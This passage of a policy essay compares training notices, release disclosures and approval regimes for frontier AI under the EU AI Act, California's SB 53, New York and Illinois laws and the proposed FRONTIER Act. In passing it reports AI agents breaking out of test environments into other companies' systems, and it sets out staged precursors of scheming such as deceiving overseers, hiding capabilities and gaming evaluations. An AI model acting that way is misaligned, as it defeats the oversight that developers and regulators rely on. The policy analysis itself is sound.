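The legal basis for the American rule was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the president ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The act allows the government to demand information, including "to perform industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". BIS has long used it to survey defence suppliers.

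Lawyers questioned almost immediately whether this law could support the AI order. In *The AI Executive Order*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected attention to turn to whether a president could use an executive order to compel private companies to make such disclosures. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that parts of the order exceeded the president's statutory powers. It cited the Act's definition of "national defense" and earlier presidents' use of the law for tangible production and supply-chain crises.

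BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already used AI models, so the government needed to know which companies could supply better ones and whether those models were reliable and secure. The Act's definition of national defence also covers homeland security and help for critical infrastructure.

This argument is more persuasive for the part of the rule that asks which companies plan to train large models, and with what hardware, because that looks a lot like an ordinary industrial survey. A permanent duty to report tests for self-replication is harder to describe that way, although BIS argued that the military had to prepare for enemies using models that can self-replicate. Congress could settle the matter by passing a statute, which a new president could not revoke the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

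### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes notification a legal duty. Article 51 classes a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

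Those last words make the rule an advance notice duty. Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that providers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and they allocate compute upfront. Early notice helps the AI Office anticipate what is coming to market. The recital adds that this is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because safeguards are harder to apply after release. The American framework of August 2026, by contrast, exempted open models.

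The notice can be brief. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for a planned run might be little more than a compute estimate and an explanation of how the developer calculated it. Kolt and colleagues would ask for far more information.

A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission, but it can argue in the notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification and the provider takes on further duties, set out in the EU's Code of Practice, to assess and reduce risks.

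If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns of it. It can also designate models below the compute threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. These powers are a useful backstop, but they can't provide advance warning if the Commission first hears about a model from a launch announcement.

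The Act's definition of a "general-purpose AI model" creates a further difficulty because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* shows. A developer might therefore argue that a model still in training is outside the Act and that no notice is due until launch. The Commission would have good grounds to reject that reading, which conflicts with recital 112 and would leave the words "will be met" with little purpose. The argument is stronger for a model that the developer never intends to sell.

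### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025, but for the first year it could not punish those that didn't. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office was to work closely with companies during that year to help them comply. The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines.

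According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million, a serious penalty for failing to send what may be a very short notice.

The Commission still has to discover that a notice is missing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). People working with AI providers can help by reporting violations through the AI Office's secure channel. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, but it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to a Commission announcement carried by the Dutch site 1848 as *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

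Outsiders can't easily tell which developers have notified the Commission. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but it doesn't have to publish the notices or their dates. Even a complete list would not show whether a developer gave notice before training, during it or after launch.

The AI Office does distinguish providers of models with systemic risk from other providers. When it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, it asked them extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, treats the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have prepared. The office could have identified the providers of models with systemic risk from their notices or from public information.

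Some politicians think the Commission still hears about important events too late. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", as Gao reports. According to GovAI, OpenAI did notify the European authorities, so his complaint may be about the timing. Article 52 would not have covered the break-in anyway, because it requires notice that a powerful model exists or is coming, not notice of what the model later does.

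### A worked example

Developers can estimate training compute before a run with a simple formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

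Suppose a developer plans a smaller model than Heron, called Wren, with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens. Training Wren would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the compute needed to trigger the American rule of 2023.

The developer uses 10,000 chips of the same type as Heron's, which together perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. The run takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days, and crosses 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days. If training starts on 1 May, Wren crosses the threshold on 29 May and finishes on 22 June.

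The latest date for the EU notice depends on when the developer knows that the total will exceed 10^25:

| When the developer knows | Latest date for notice | Stage of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April, when managers approve the full run | 15 April | 16 days before training starts |
| 20 May, when managers extend a run first planned to stop below the threshold | 3 June | 5 days after Wren crosses the threshold |
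| 29 May, when Wren crosses the threshold unexpectedly | 12 June | 10 days before training ends |

The first case should be the normal one. A run needs 80 per cent more compute than the threshold to reach Wren's size, and a developer is unlikely to use that much extra by accident. The second case is more plausible, because developers may keep training a model that is still improving. A developer that wants to delay its notice also has a reason to approve a small run first and extend it later. The Commission could ask for the planning documents, but it would first have to suspect that the developer had done this.

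Even in the first case, 16 days is a short warning. Wren's managers could shorten it further by approving the run just before it starts. If they approved it on 1 May, the notice would be due on 15 May, two weeks into training. Under Recital 112, developers are expected to know before training ends, but not necessarily before it begins, whether a model will meet the threshold. The EU rule therefore doesn't guarantee notice before a run starts. The American proposal could have given up to six months' warning, but only for much larger runs.

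### What a compute threshold misses

The usual objection to these rules is that compute is a weak proxy for danger. A small model trained on the right biological data could do more harm than a much larger one that writes marketing copy. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and call for other approaches to specialised models that need little compute. Biden's order addressed one such case by setting the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for other models.

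Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. Suppose a year after Wren, a developer can reach the same ability with half the compute. The new model needs only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's presumption doesn't cover it, even though it is just as dangerous. Lawmakers can lower the threshold to compensate, but then it will cover more harmless models too. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, and the AI Act lets the Commission amend the figure without new legislation.

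Supporters can reply that a crude threshold is acceptable if crossing it triggers only a light duty. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer sends an unnecessary notice. Crossing the threshold may be a good enough reason to ask about a model, even though it would be a poor reason to ban one. This reply is less convincing in the EU, where crossing the threshold brings further obligations as well as the notice. It helps that providers can rebut the presumption, but they have to make the case.

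A dangerous model below the compute threshold is a bigger problem, because its developer doesn't have to give notice. The EU rule partly covers this case, since the duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A provider whose smaller model turned out to have such capabilities would also have to notify, but would usually discover them through tests, when training was well advanced or complete.

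Another objection is that developers increasingly improve models after the main run, through further training or by letting them compute for longer before answering. The rules differ on how they count later training. Biden's order counted all the compute used to train a model, but the BIS proposal referred to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. Under the BIS proposal, a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 4 × 10^25 in later training could have argued that it owed no notice, because only the total exceeded the threshold. The EU's cumulative count is harder to avoid because Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, though it refers only to work done before deployment.

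Neither rule counts inference, the computing a model does when it answers questions or carries out tasks. Wren might be dangerous if it has ten hours to attack a computer network, even if it is unremarkable with only ten seconds. Officials can't learn whether this is so from a training notice, but they do learn that there is a model to test.

The American duty to report computing clusters would have given them another clue. BIS proposed to cover clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. The chips in these clusters can run models as well as train them. Heron's 100,000 chips reach exactly that figure, so one more chip would have made the cluster reportable. Wren's cluster has a tenth of that capacity.

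Developers could also try to avoid the count by training abroad or misdescribing their runs. Sastry and colleagues list evasion among the main limits of governing AI through compute. The BIS proposal covered American companies' foreign branches, and Biden's order also called for rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. Neither would have covered a developer with its own chips outside the United States and no American presence.

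Pistillo and Stix propose tying reports to capabilities instead. Governments and developers would agree on "red lines" for dangerous abilities and then identify weaker abilities that usually precede them. A developer would tell a safety institute as soon as it found one of these precursors in internal tests, and the institute would protect the information more strictly as the model approached a red line. Anthropic's safety policy already included a simple version of this in 2024, a promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second security level.

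A reporting duty triggered by capability test results would give officials more useful information than a FLOP count and would catch small but dangerous models. But it would depend on how well developers test and how honestly they interpret the results, and developers could not give notice until they had a partly trained model to test.

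## The case for disclosure at release, and the dispute over internal use

A training notice reaches a few officials, who may be too busy to act on it. Some people would prefer that developers publish their safety findings on the day they release a model. California made this a legal requirement in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on California's.

### Publication instead of a private warning

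When a developer publishes its test results, outside researchers can try to reproduce them, customers can compare them with a rival's, and reporters can ask about whatever is missing. A private notice helps only the organisations that officials decide to tell, and it can leak.

Publication also helps lawmakers write later rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state as betting that disclosure will supply the information future AI policy needs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the dilemma behind that bet, which is that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. In response, California lets companies design their own safeguards, since they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check it. *The California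 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach for the state.

Mandatory disclosure has support beyond California. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The Illinois bill passed the state's House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress copy the state laws into federal law and then override the states.

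OpenAI's support probably also reflects how little the laws require of a company that already publishes system cards. A system card satisfies all three laws if it contains the required information. The laws matter more for companies that publish late or not at all. A large developer that took twelve weeks to publish a system card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would now be breaking California law if its model was big enough. The Seoul commitments had no such clear deadline.

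But a report that appears on launch day gives nobody time to prepare. If it reveals that a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, hospitals and attackers learn this at the same time. Supporters of publication can answer that a developer can also brief officials and trusted partners, though the law doesn't require it.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into several runs.

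A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A small company's report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Under the codified text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, they must also include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

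New York and Illinois define "deploy" the same way. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, copying or modification, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving a model to trusted partners so they can repair their own systems therefore seems to count as deployment. Heron, the hypothetical model, goes to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Its developer would have to publish a report by 1 September, which would give the public a month's warning, largely by accident. If the developer described the preview as an evaluation, it could delay the report until 1 October.

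SB 53 does not count staff use as deployment, but it covers such use through the safety framework that large developers must publish. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the framework must set out the risk assessments and safeguards that come before a public release or extensive internal use. It must also address the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Suppose Heron's developer sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, and staff start using Heron on 15 June. If the developer finishes assessing this use before the end of June, the summary is due on 30 June, 15 days after the use began. If it finishes in July, the summary is due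 on 30 September, 107 days after the use began.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced the original text with text close to that of California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

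| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Public report on a model | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, to the state's emergency management agency |
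| Filing needed before a large developer may operate | None | Statement of identity and ownership | Statement of identity and ownership |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

In New York, a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule for its summaries. Illinois's most distinctive addition is the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together have become a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere.

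Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require a framework until 2028, but its clause on transparency reports has no start date and so should apply from January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's summary seems to put the reports in 2028 as well. If the earlier date is right, large developers will spend a year reporting on assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. Few companies should have trouble with this, since California already requires a framework.

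### What the state laws require in advance

These disclosures give very little advance notice. A developer can publish the transparency report at the same time as it releases the model, and the internal-use summaries describe assessments it has already made. A safety framework does exist before any particular release, and in it the developer commits to reviewing the risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively. But the developer doesn't have to tell anyone that a review is happening, and nobody can learn from the framework that a particular model will go into use on a particular date.

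The only true precondition is the statement that New York and Illinois require. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. Like a business registration, the statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. It contains nothing about the model, and one filing covers all of a developer's models for two years in New York or one year in Illinois, after which the developer must renew it. The statement does give officials a way to contact the company, and Illinois will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

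The penalties are also small. Fines in New York and Illinois are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The chips alone for Heron's training run cost about $418 million, so the maximum first fine would be about a quarter of 1 per cent of that. A company would probably worry more about the embarrassment. In all three states, it is also a violation to make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or to fail to follow the company's own framework. This improves on the voluntary arrangements because an attorney general can now enforce the promises a company makes on its website.

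### How the laws work in practice

Only California's law has been in force long enough to provide any evidence, and it has provided little. Singer and colleagues treat many of the important choices as still open a year after the law passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. One of the writers of their report has since joined the state office that receives the summaries, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to send them.

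The best-known test of the law was the Hugging Face break-in. GovAI notes that California officials placed it below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The definition of a critical safety incident, which is much the same in all three states, suggests why. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside both categories.

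California's government has already concluded that disclosure is not enough. On 18 November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, it published recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. Singer and colleagues also call SB 53 a first step, though a more useful one than the governor's announcement implies, because they expect later rules to draw on the evidence it produces.

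### The European model report

The European Union also asks for a report at release, but the report goes to a regulator. Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to write a model report before they put such a model on the European market, and to give the AI Office access to the report by the time they do.

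The report must explain why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable, how it assessed and reduced them, and what outside evaluators found. This is much more than a small company must publish in California. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, while the public gets at most a summary.

The Code lets a signatory deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead, and if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The model can therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the main evidence. An update to a report is due within five business days.

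One part of the chapter sets an earlier deadline. A developer must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model under Article 52, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the framework. For a company's first model with systemic risk, the office should see the framework about a week before launch. For later models, the office will usually have the framework already and may receive nothing new until release day.

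The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

### The objection from internal use

The American reports and the European one are all timed to a model's release outside the company. Critics think this is too late, because the most important decision is now whether to start using the model inside the company.

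Heron's staff use it for 78 days before the partners' preview and 108 days before the public release. The gap would hardly matter if they only used it to write emails, but developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two leading labs had disclosed this in the same week of September. Suppose Heron spends the summer designing experiments and writing training code for its successor. By the time anyone outside reads a report on Heron, the successor may already be in training, based partly on choices Heron made. If Heron had a hidden fault, the developer may have copied it into a more capable system.

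The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input and the successor does the same. A rule that applies only when a product launches could miss several generations of models. Singer and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to SB 53, list this among the problems California still has to address.

The incidents of 2026 have badly weakened one possible argument for disclosure at release, that a model inside a company has few users and can do little harm to the public. That argument was fair in 2023. GovAI describes agents that broke out of testing environments to get into other companies' systems, and an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The people harmed when an agent escapes during testing are not the model's customers, and disclosure at release comes too late to protect them.

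The Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) letter to Senate leaders drew this conclusion in September. Its signatories, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had argued a year earlier in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient", while accepting that the law holds developers to their own commitments.

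The state laws also have a gap in coverage. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have to send internal-use summaries. A company could raise billions from investors, train a model larger than Heron, and use it only for its own research. It would not have to send summaries, because it had no sales, or publish a transparency report, because it had not deployed the model. The states could be sure of hearing only about critical incidents, which the company would still have to report.

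A duty to give notice before internal deployment would close both gaps. The notice could be a short statement that a new model is about to go into use, how many people will have it, and which systems it can reach. Officials could then ask how the company will monitor the model and protect its weights. Some people also want a compulsory pause at this point, which is a form of approval.

### Notice when a model shows a warning sign

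Pistillo and Stix propose tying notice to test results, which would also end the dependence on launch dates. Their trigger is a "precursory capability", a simpler skill without which a dangerous ability is impossible. In their example, a burglar must be able to hold tools before learning about locks, and must know about locks to empty a vault. The approach comes from nuclear safety, where engineers trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident.

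Pistillo and Stix sort these skills into zones that lead up to a red line. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the mildest zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason about the people who oversee it, and then about the need to undermine them. Later, it can lie about its goals or pretend to be less capable than it is. In the last zone, it can game evaluations undetected.

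The example shows why a legislator would have to choose the zone carefully. Every current frontier model can reason about itself to some extent, so officials would learn nothing from a notice at that stage. At the other end, a model that can game its tests unnoticed will not produce the result meant to trigger the notice. Even a model that can hide its abilities, two zones earlier, may pass undetected. A useful trigger would have to come before that, when a model has started to reason about evading oversight but can't yet evade it well.

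Anthropic and OpenAI already had lists of this kind in 2024 for one dangerous ability, autonomy. Both lists included self-replication, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, but they differed in other respects, and each company decided for itself what would follow from a positive result. Pistillo and Stix want one list for all developers, so that an institute receiving notices from several companies could compare the notices.

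For Heron, the benefit could be considerable, and no state law offers anything comparable. Heron's developer gets early test scores on 29 March and runs full tests from 26 May. If a warning sign appeared in March, a safety institute would hear of it 78 days before staff began to use the model and 186 days before the public did. If it appeared only in the full tests, the institute would still have nearly three weeks before internal use.

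Pistillo and Stix support their case with precedents from other industries. For example, American nuclear regulators learn a reactor's planned maximum power before it runs. But they learn it during licensing, when they can still refuse a license, so the precedent supports requiring approval at least as well as it supports requiring notice.

Shevlane and colleagues (2023), whom Pistillo and Stix discuss, worried that sharing evaluation results could intensify the race between developers, and suggested withholding the details until deployment. If a company learned that a rival's unfinished model could already find serious software flaws, it might cut short its own safety work to catch up. Pistillo and Stix reply that a safety institute doesn't compete with anyone and can keep the results confidential. Their answer is reasonable as long as the institute stays neutral and secure, which the administration's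 treatment of CAISI has made harder to assume in the United States.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a disclosure requirement aimed at automated research. Major developers would have to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the plan as a way to give Washington a closer look while Jay Clayton's task force works out the government's relationship with developers.

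A disclosure duty based on how extensively a company uses its models internally would apply even if the company never sold its best model. But the extent of internal use is hard to measure. One developer's models might write nearly all of its code while people choose every experiment, and another's might write much less code but decide which experiments to run. The first company would look more automated if officials counted lines of code, though the second has probably given up more control.

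Disclosing an existing practice isn't advance notice. To provide advance notice, a rule would need to specify a step that a company has not yet taken, such as first letting a model start large training runs without a person's consent. Such a step is fairly easy to recognise because somebody has to change the permissions.

California's November recommendations also include transparency into automated AI research and a power to cap its most dangerous forms. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress considers the danger urgent enough for Congress to act through a special committee of both houses. Neither proposal has become law, so for now officials rely mostly on what developers choose to publish to learn how much AI development is automated.

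### Burden, vagueness and secrecy

Opponents object even to the existing laws. The R Street Institute put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of the state AI policies it likes least, and complained of "mountains of paperwork" and "unclear reporting requirements". The complaint about paperwork is weak for transparency reports, since most large developers wrote similar documents before any law required them. It is stronger for notice of internal use, because a company makes many versions of a model during development and researchers may try a new one every week. If each version needed its own notice, the company would send about 50 a year, and officials would soon stop reading them.

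The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. The New York and Illinois laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company but do not define "extensively". Internal deployment rarely has a launch date. A few engineers try a half-trained version, then a team adopts it, and after some weeks it is running unattended on the company's servers. Two honest developers could pick dates months apart. The laws also let each large developer explain in its own framework when it considers a model "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, so the company partly decides when the requirement applies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often delayed legislation.

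A notice rule could avoid some of these problems by using cruder tests. It might apply when more than 100 employees have access to a model, or when the model can change code in the training system without review. These thresholds are arbitrary, and a company could stay just below them, but they would be easy to check and a developer would know whether the rule applied.

The most awkward problem for people who favour publication is that the laws they support keep the internal-use summaries confidential. They argue that thousands of outsiders can examine a public report, but New York and Illinois exempt the summaries from freedom of information requests and limit which officials may read them. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a summary of what an unreleased model can do would help rivals, and a description of its weak safeguards would help thieves. But it makes oversight depend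 on whether a few officials read the summaries and act, which publication was supposed to prevent.

A legislator could compromise by requiring the developer to publish one line stating that it had begun to use a new model internally, and to send the details to the state. Rivals would learn little besides the date, though even that would be useful to a company trying to guess when a competitor will launch.

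## The case for notice followed by government approval

A developer that publishes a report or sends a private notice still decides whether to go ahead. Suppose Heron's developer tells a safety institute on 27 May that the model can plan attacks on hospital networks, and the institute concludes that nobody should use Heron until its safeguards improve. Unless the law gives the institute further powers, it can only ask the developer to wait.

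A warning is useful even to a recipient that cannot block the decision. In this case the institute could help hospitals repair their software before Heron's public release on 1 October. But some risks leave outsiders little to do in the time available. Anthropic (2026) points out in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments, that surveillance systems and stockpiles against a biological attack take years to build. If a model might escape its developer's control during internal use, outsiders have nothing to repair. The case for approval is therefore stronger for biological weapons and loss of control than for cyberattacks, even though Executive Order 14409 uses cyber capability to decide which models the government should see.

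In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes. He favoured transparency rules in earlier years because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He now thinks that models should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws, according to the company's summary of its proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

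### Three legal forms

Lawmakers have three ways to give officials the power to stop a company's decision. The three differ in what officials must do to stop it and in whether the company may proceed if officials do nothing.

| Form | If officials do nothing | To stop the decision, officials must | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify and wait | The company may proceed when the window closes | Persuade a court | Large mergers |
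| Notify with a right to object | The company may proceed when the window closes | Object before the window closes | First tests of a new drug on people |
| Prior permission | The company must keep waiting | Withhold consent | Sale of a new drug |

Merger control shows how notify and wait works. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger send details to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they may close the deal. An agency with doubts can make a "second request" for documents, and the companies normally can't close until 30 days after they supply those documents. After that, the agency has to go to court to block the merger. The agencies make second requests for only a few per cent of filings, so most companies wait no more than a month.

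Under the same rule, Heron's developer would have to file by 2 August to begin previewing the model to trusted partners on 1 September. If officials asked for more test results on 20 August and the developer supplied them on 10 September, the preview could not begin before 10 October.

A waiting period protects the public less from a dangerous model than from a bad merger. Merging companies stay separate while they wait, so the harm has not begun. Heron already exists while its developer waits, so staff could misuse it or thieves could steal it. A court can break up a merged company years later, but nobody can recall published weights. The merger agencies also have decades of evidence about how mergers affect prices, whereas testers may fail to draw out a model's abilities. And a developer can keep changing a model until the day it ships, so the version officials reviewed may differ from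 the one released.

A right to object lets the agency make the decision instead of a judge. For example, an American drug company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold.

Requiring prior permission is stricter still. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, offer the regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as models for AI. A reactor's developer, for instance, needs a permit to build it and a licence to run it. Prior permission protects best against a danger that officials have not had time to study, because the product stays off the market until they have. But an understaffed agency can also hold up a harmless model for months without reaching a decision.

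### From notification to preapproval

A government could introduce prior permission gradually. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would first require developers to notify the government of planned frontier training runs, which at the time meant runs of about 10^26 FLOP. As models became more capable, regulators would also require a risk assessment before each run. The developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear operators write. It would set out the expected capabilities and risks, the security arrangements and the testing plans, and independent assessors could comment on it. Eventually, particular runs might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do.

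Release would require a separate review. Developers would share their own test results, then let safety institutes test the models, and finally obtain a regulator's authorisation to deploy any that might be high-risk. Belfield would enforce oversight mainly through access to chips, so that a company that refused it could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check national regimes, and countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

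The safety case for training is the weak point. A reactor's designers know its maximum power before they build it, but in January Heron's managers can forecast only the model's general ability. The managers could show how they will protect the weights, when they will test the model and what result would make them stop. A regulator could reasonably approve or reject those plans, but it would still know little about the finished model, so approval of training could not replace approval of release.

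Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of compute, and accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if that changed. Trump rescinded the federal duty to report training runs four months after Belfield's paper appeared, so the United States no longer has even the plan's first stage.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the government stop a model but would not require developers to seek approval or wait before releasing one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office.

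Much of the bill follows the state laws. Like them, it would require a public report at deployment, an ownership statement and a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but developers would file the last two with the Commerce Department. The bill would bar states from enforcing new duties of their own on transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

The bill goes further than the state laws for very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private evaluator, and give it access to their staff, records and systems. The evaluator would cover internal use as well as released models and report to the department at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to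 tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed cause, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

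In Heron's case, the evaluator might find an imminent risk on 1 August, and the Secretary might serve a provisional order on 5 August. The developer would have until 15 August to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, so by 14 September at the latest. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, but the Secretary could replace it on 14 September with a final order, which would last until 13 December and could then be renewed on new findings. The developer would miss the planned dates for both Heron's preview and its public release. Breaking an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

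The FRONTIER Act gives officials a right to object without a notice window. It doesn't require a developer to tell them that a particular model is coming. If Heron's evaluator delivered its regular report in April, the next might not be due until October. The department could demand an extra assessment at any time, but it would first need a reason to ask. Officials therefore might not learn about a release they had the power to stop until it happened.

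The emergency power covers developers that use a model only for their own research and sell nothing, a group the state laws largely miss. But because these developers have no revenue, they would not have to hire an evaluator, so the Secretary might never learn of the danger.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Semafor thought only one bill had a chance of passing before then, a different one that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were preparing with the majority leader, John Thune. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

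### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

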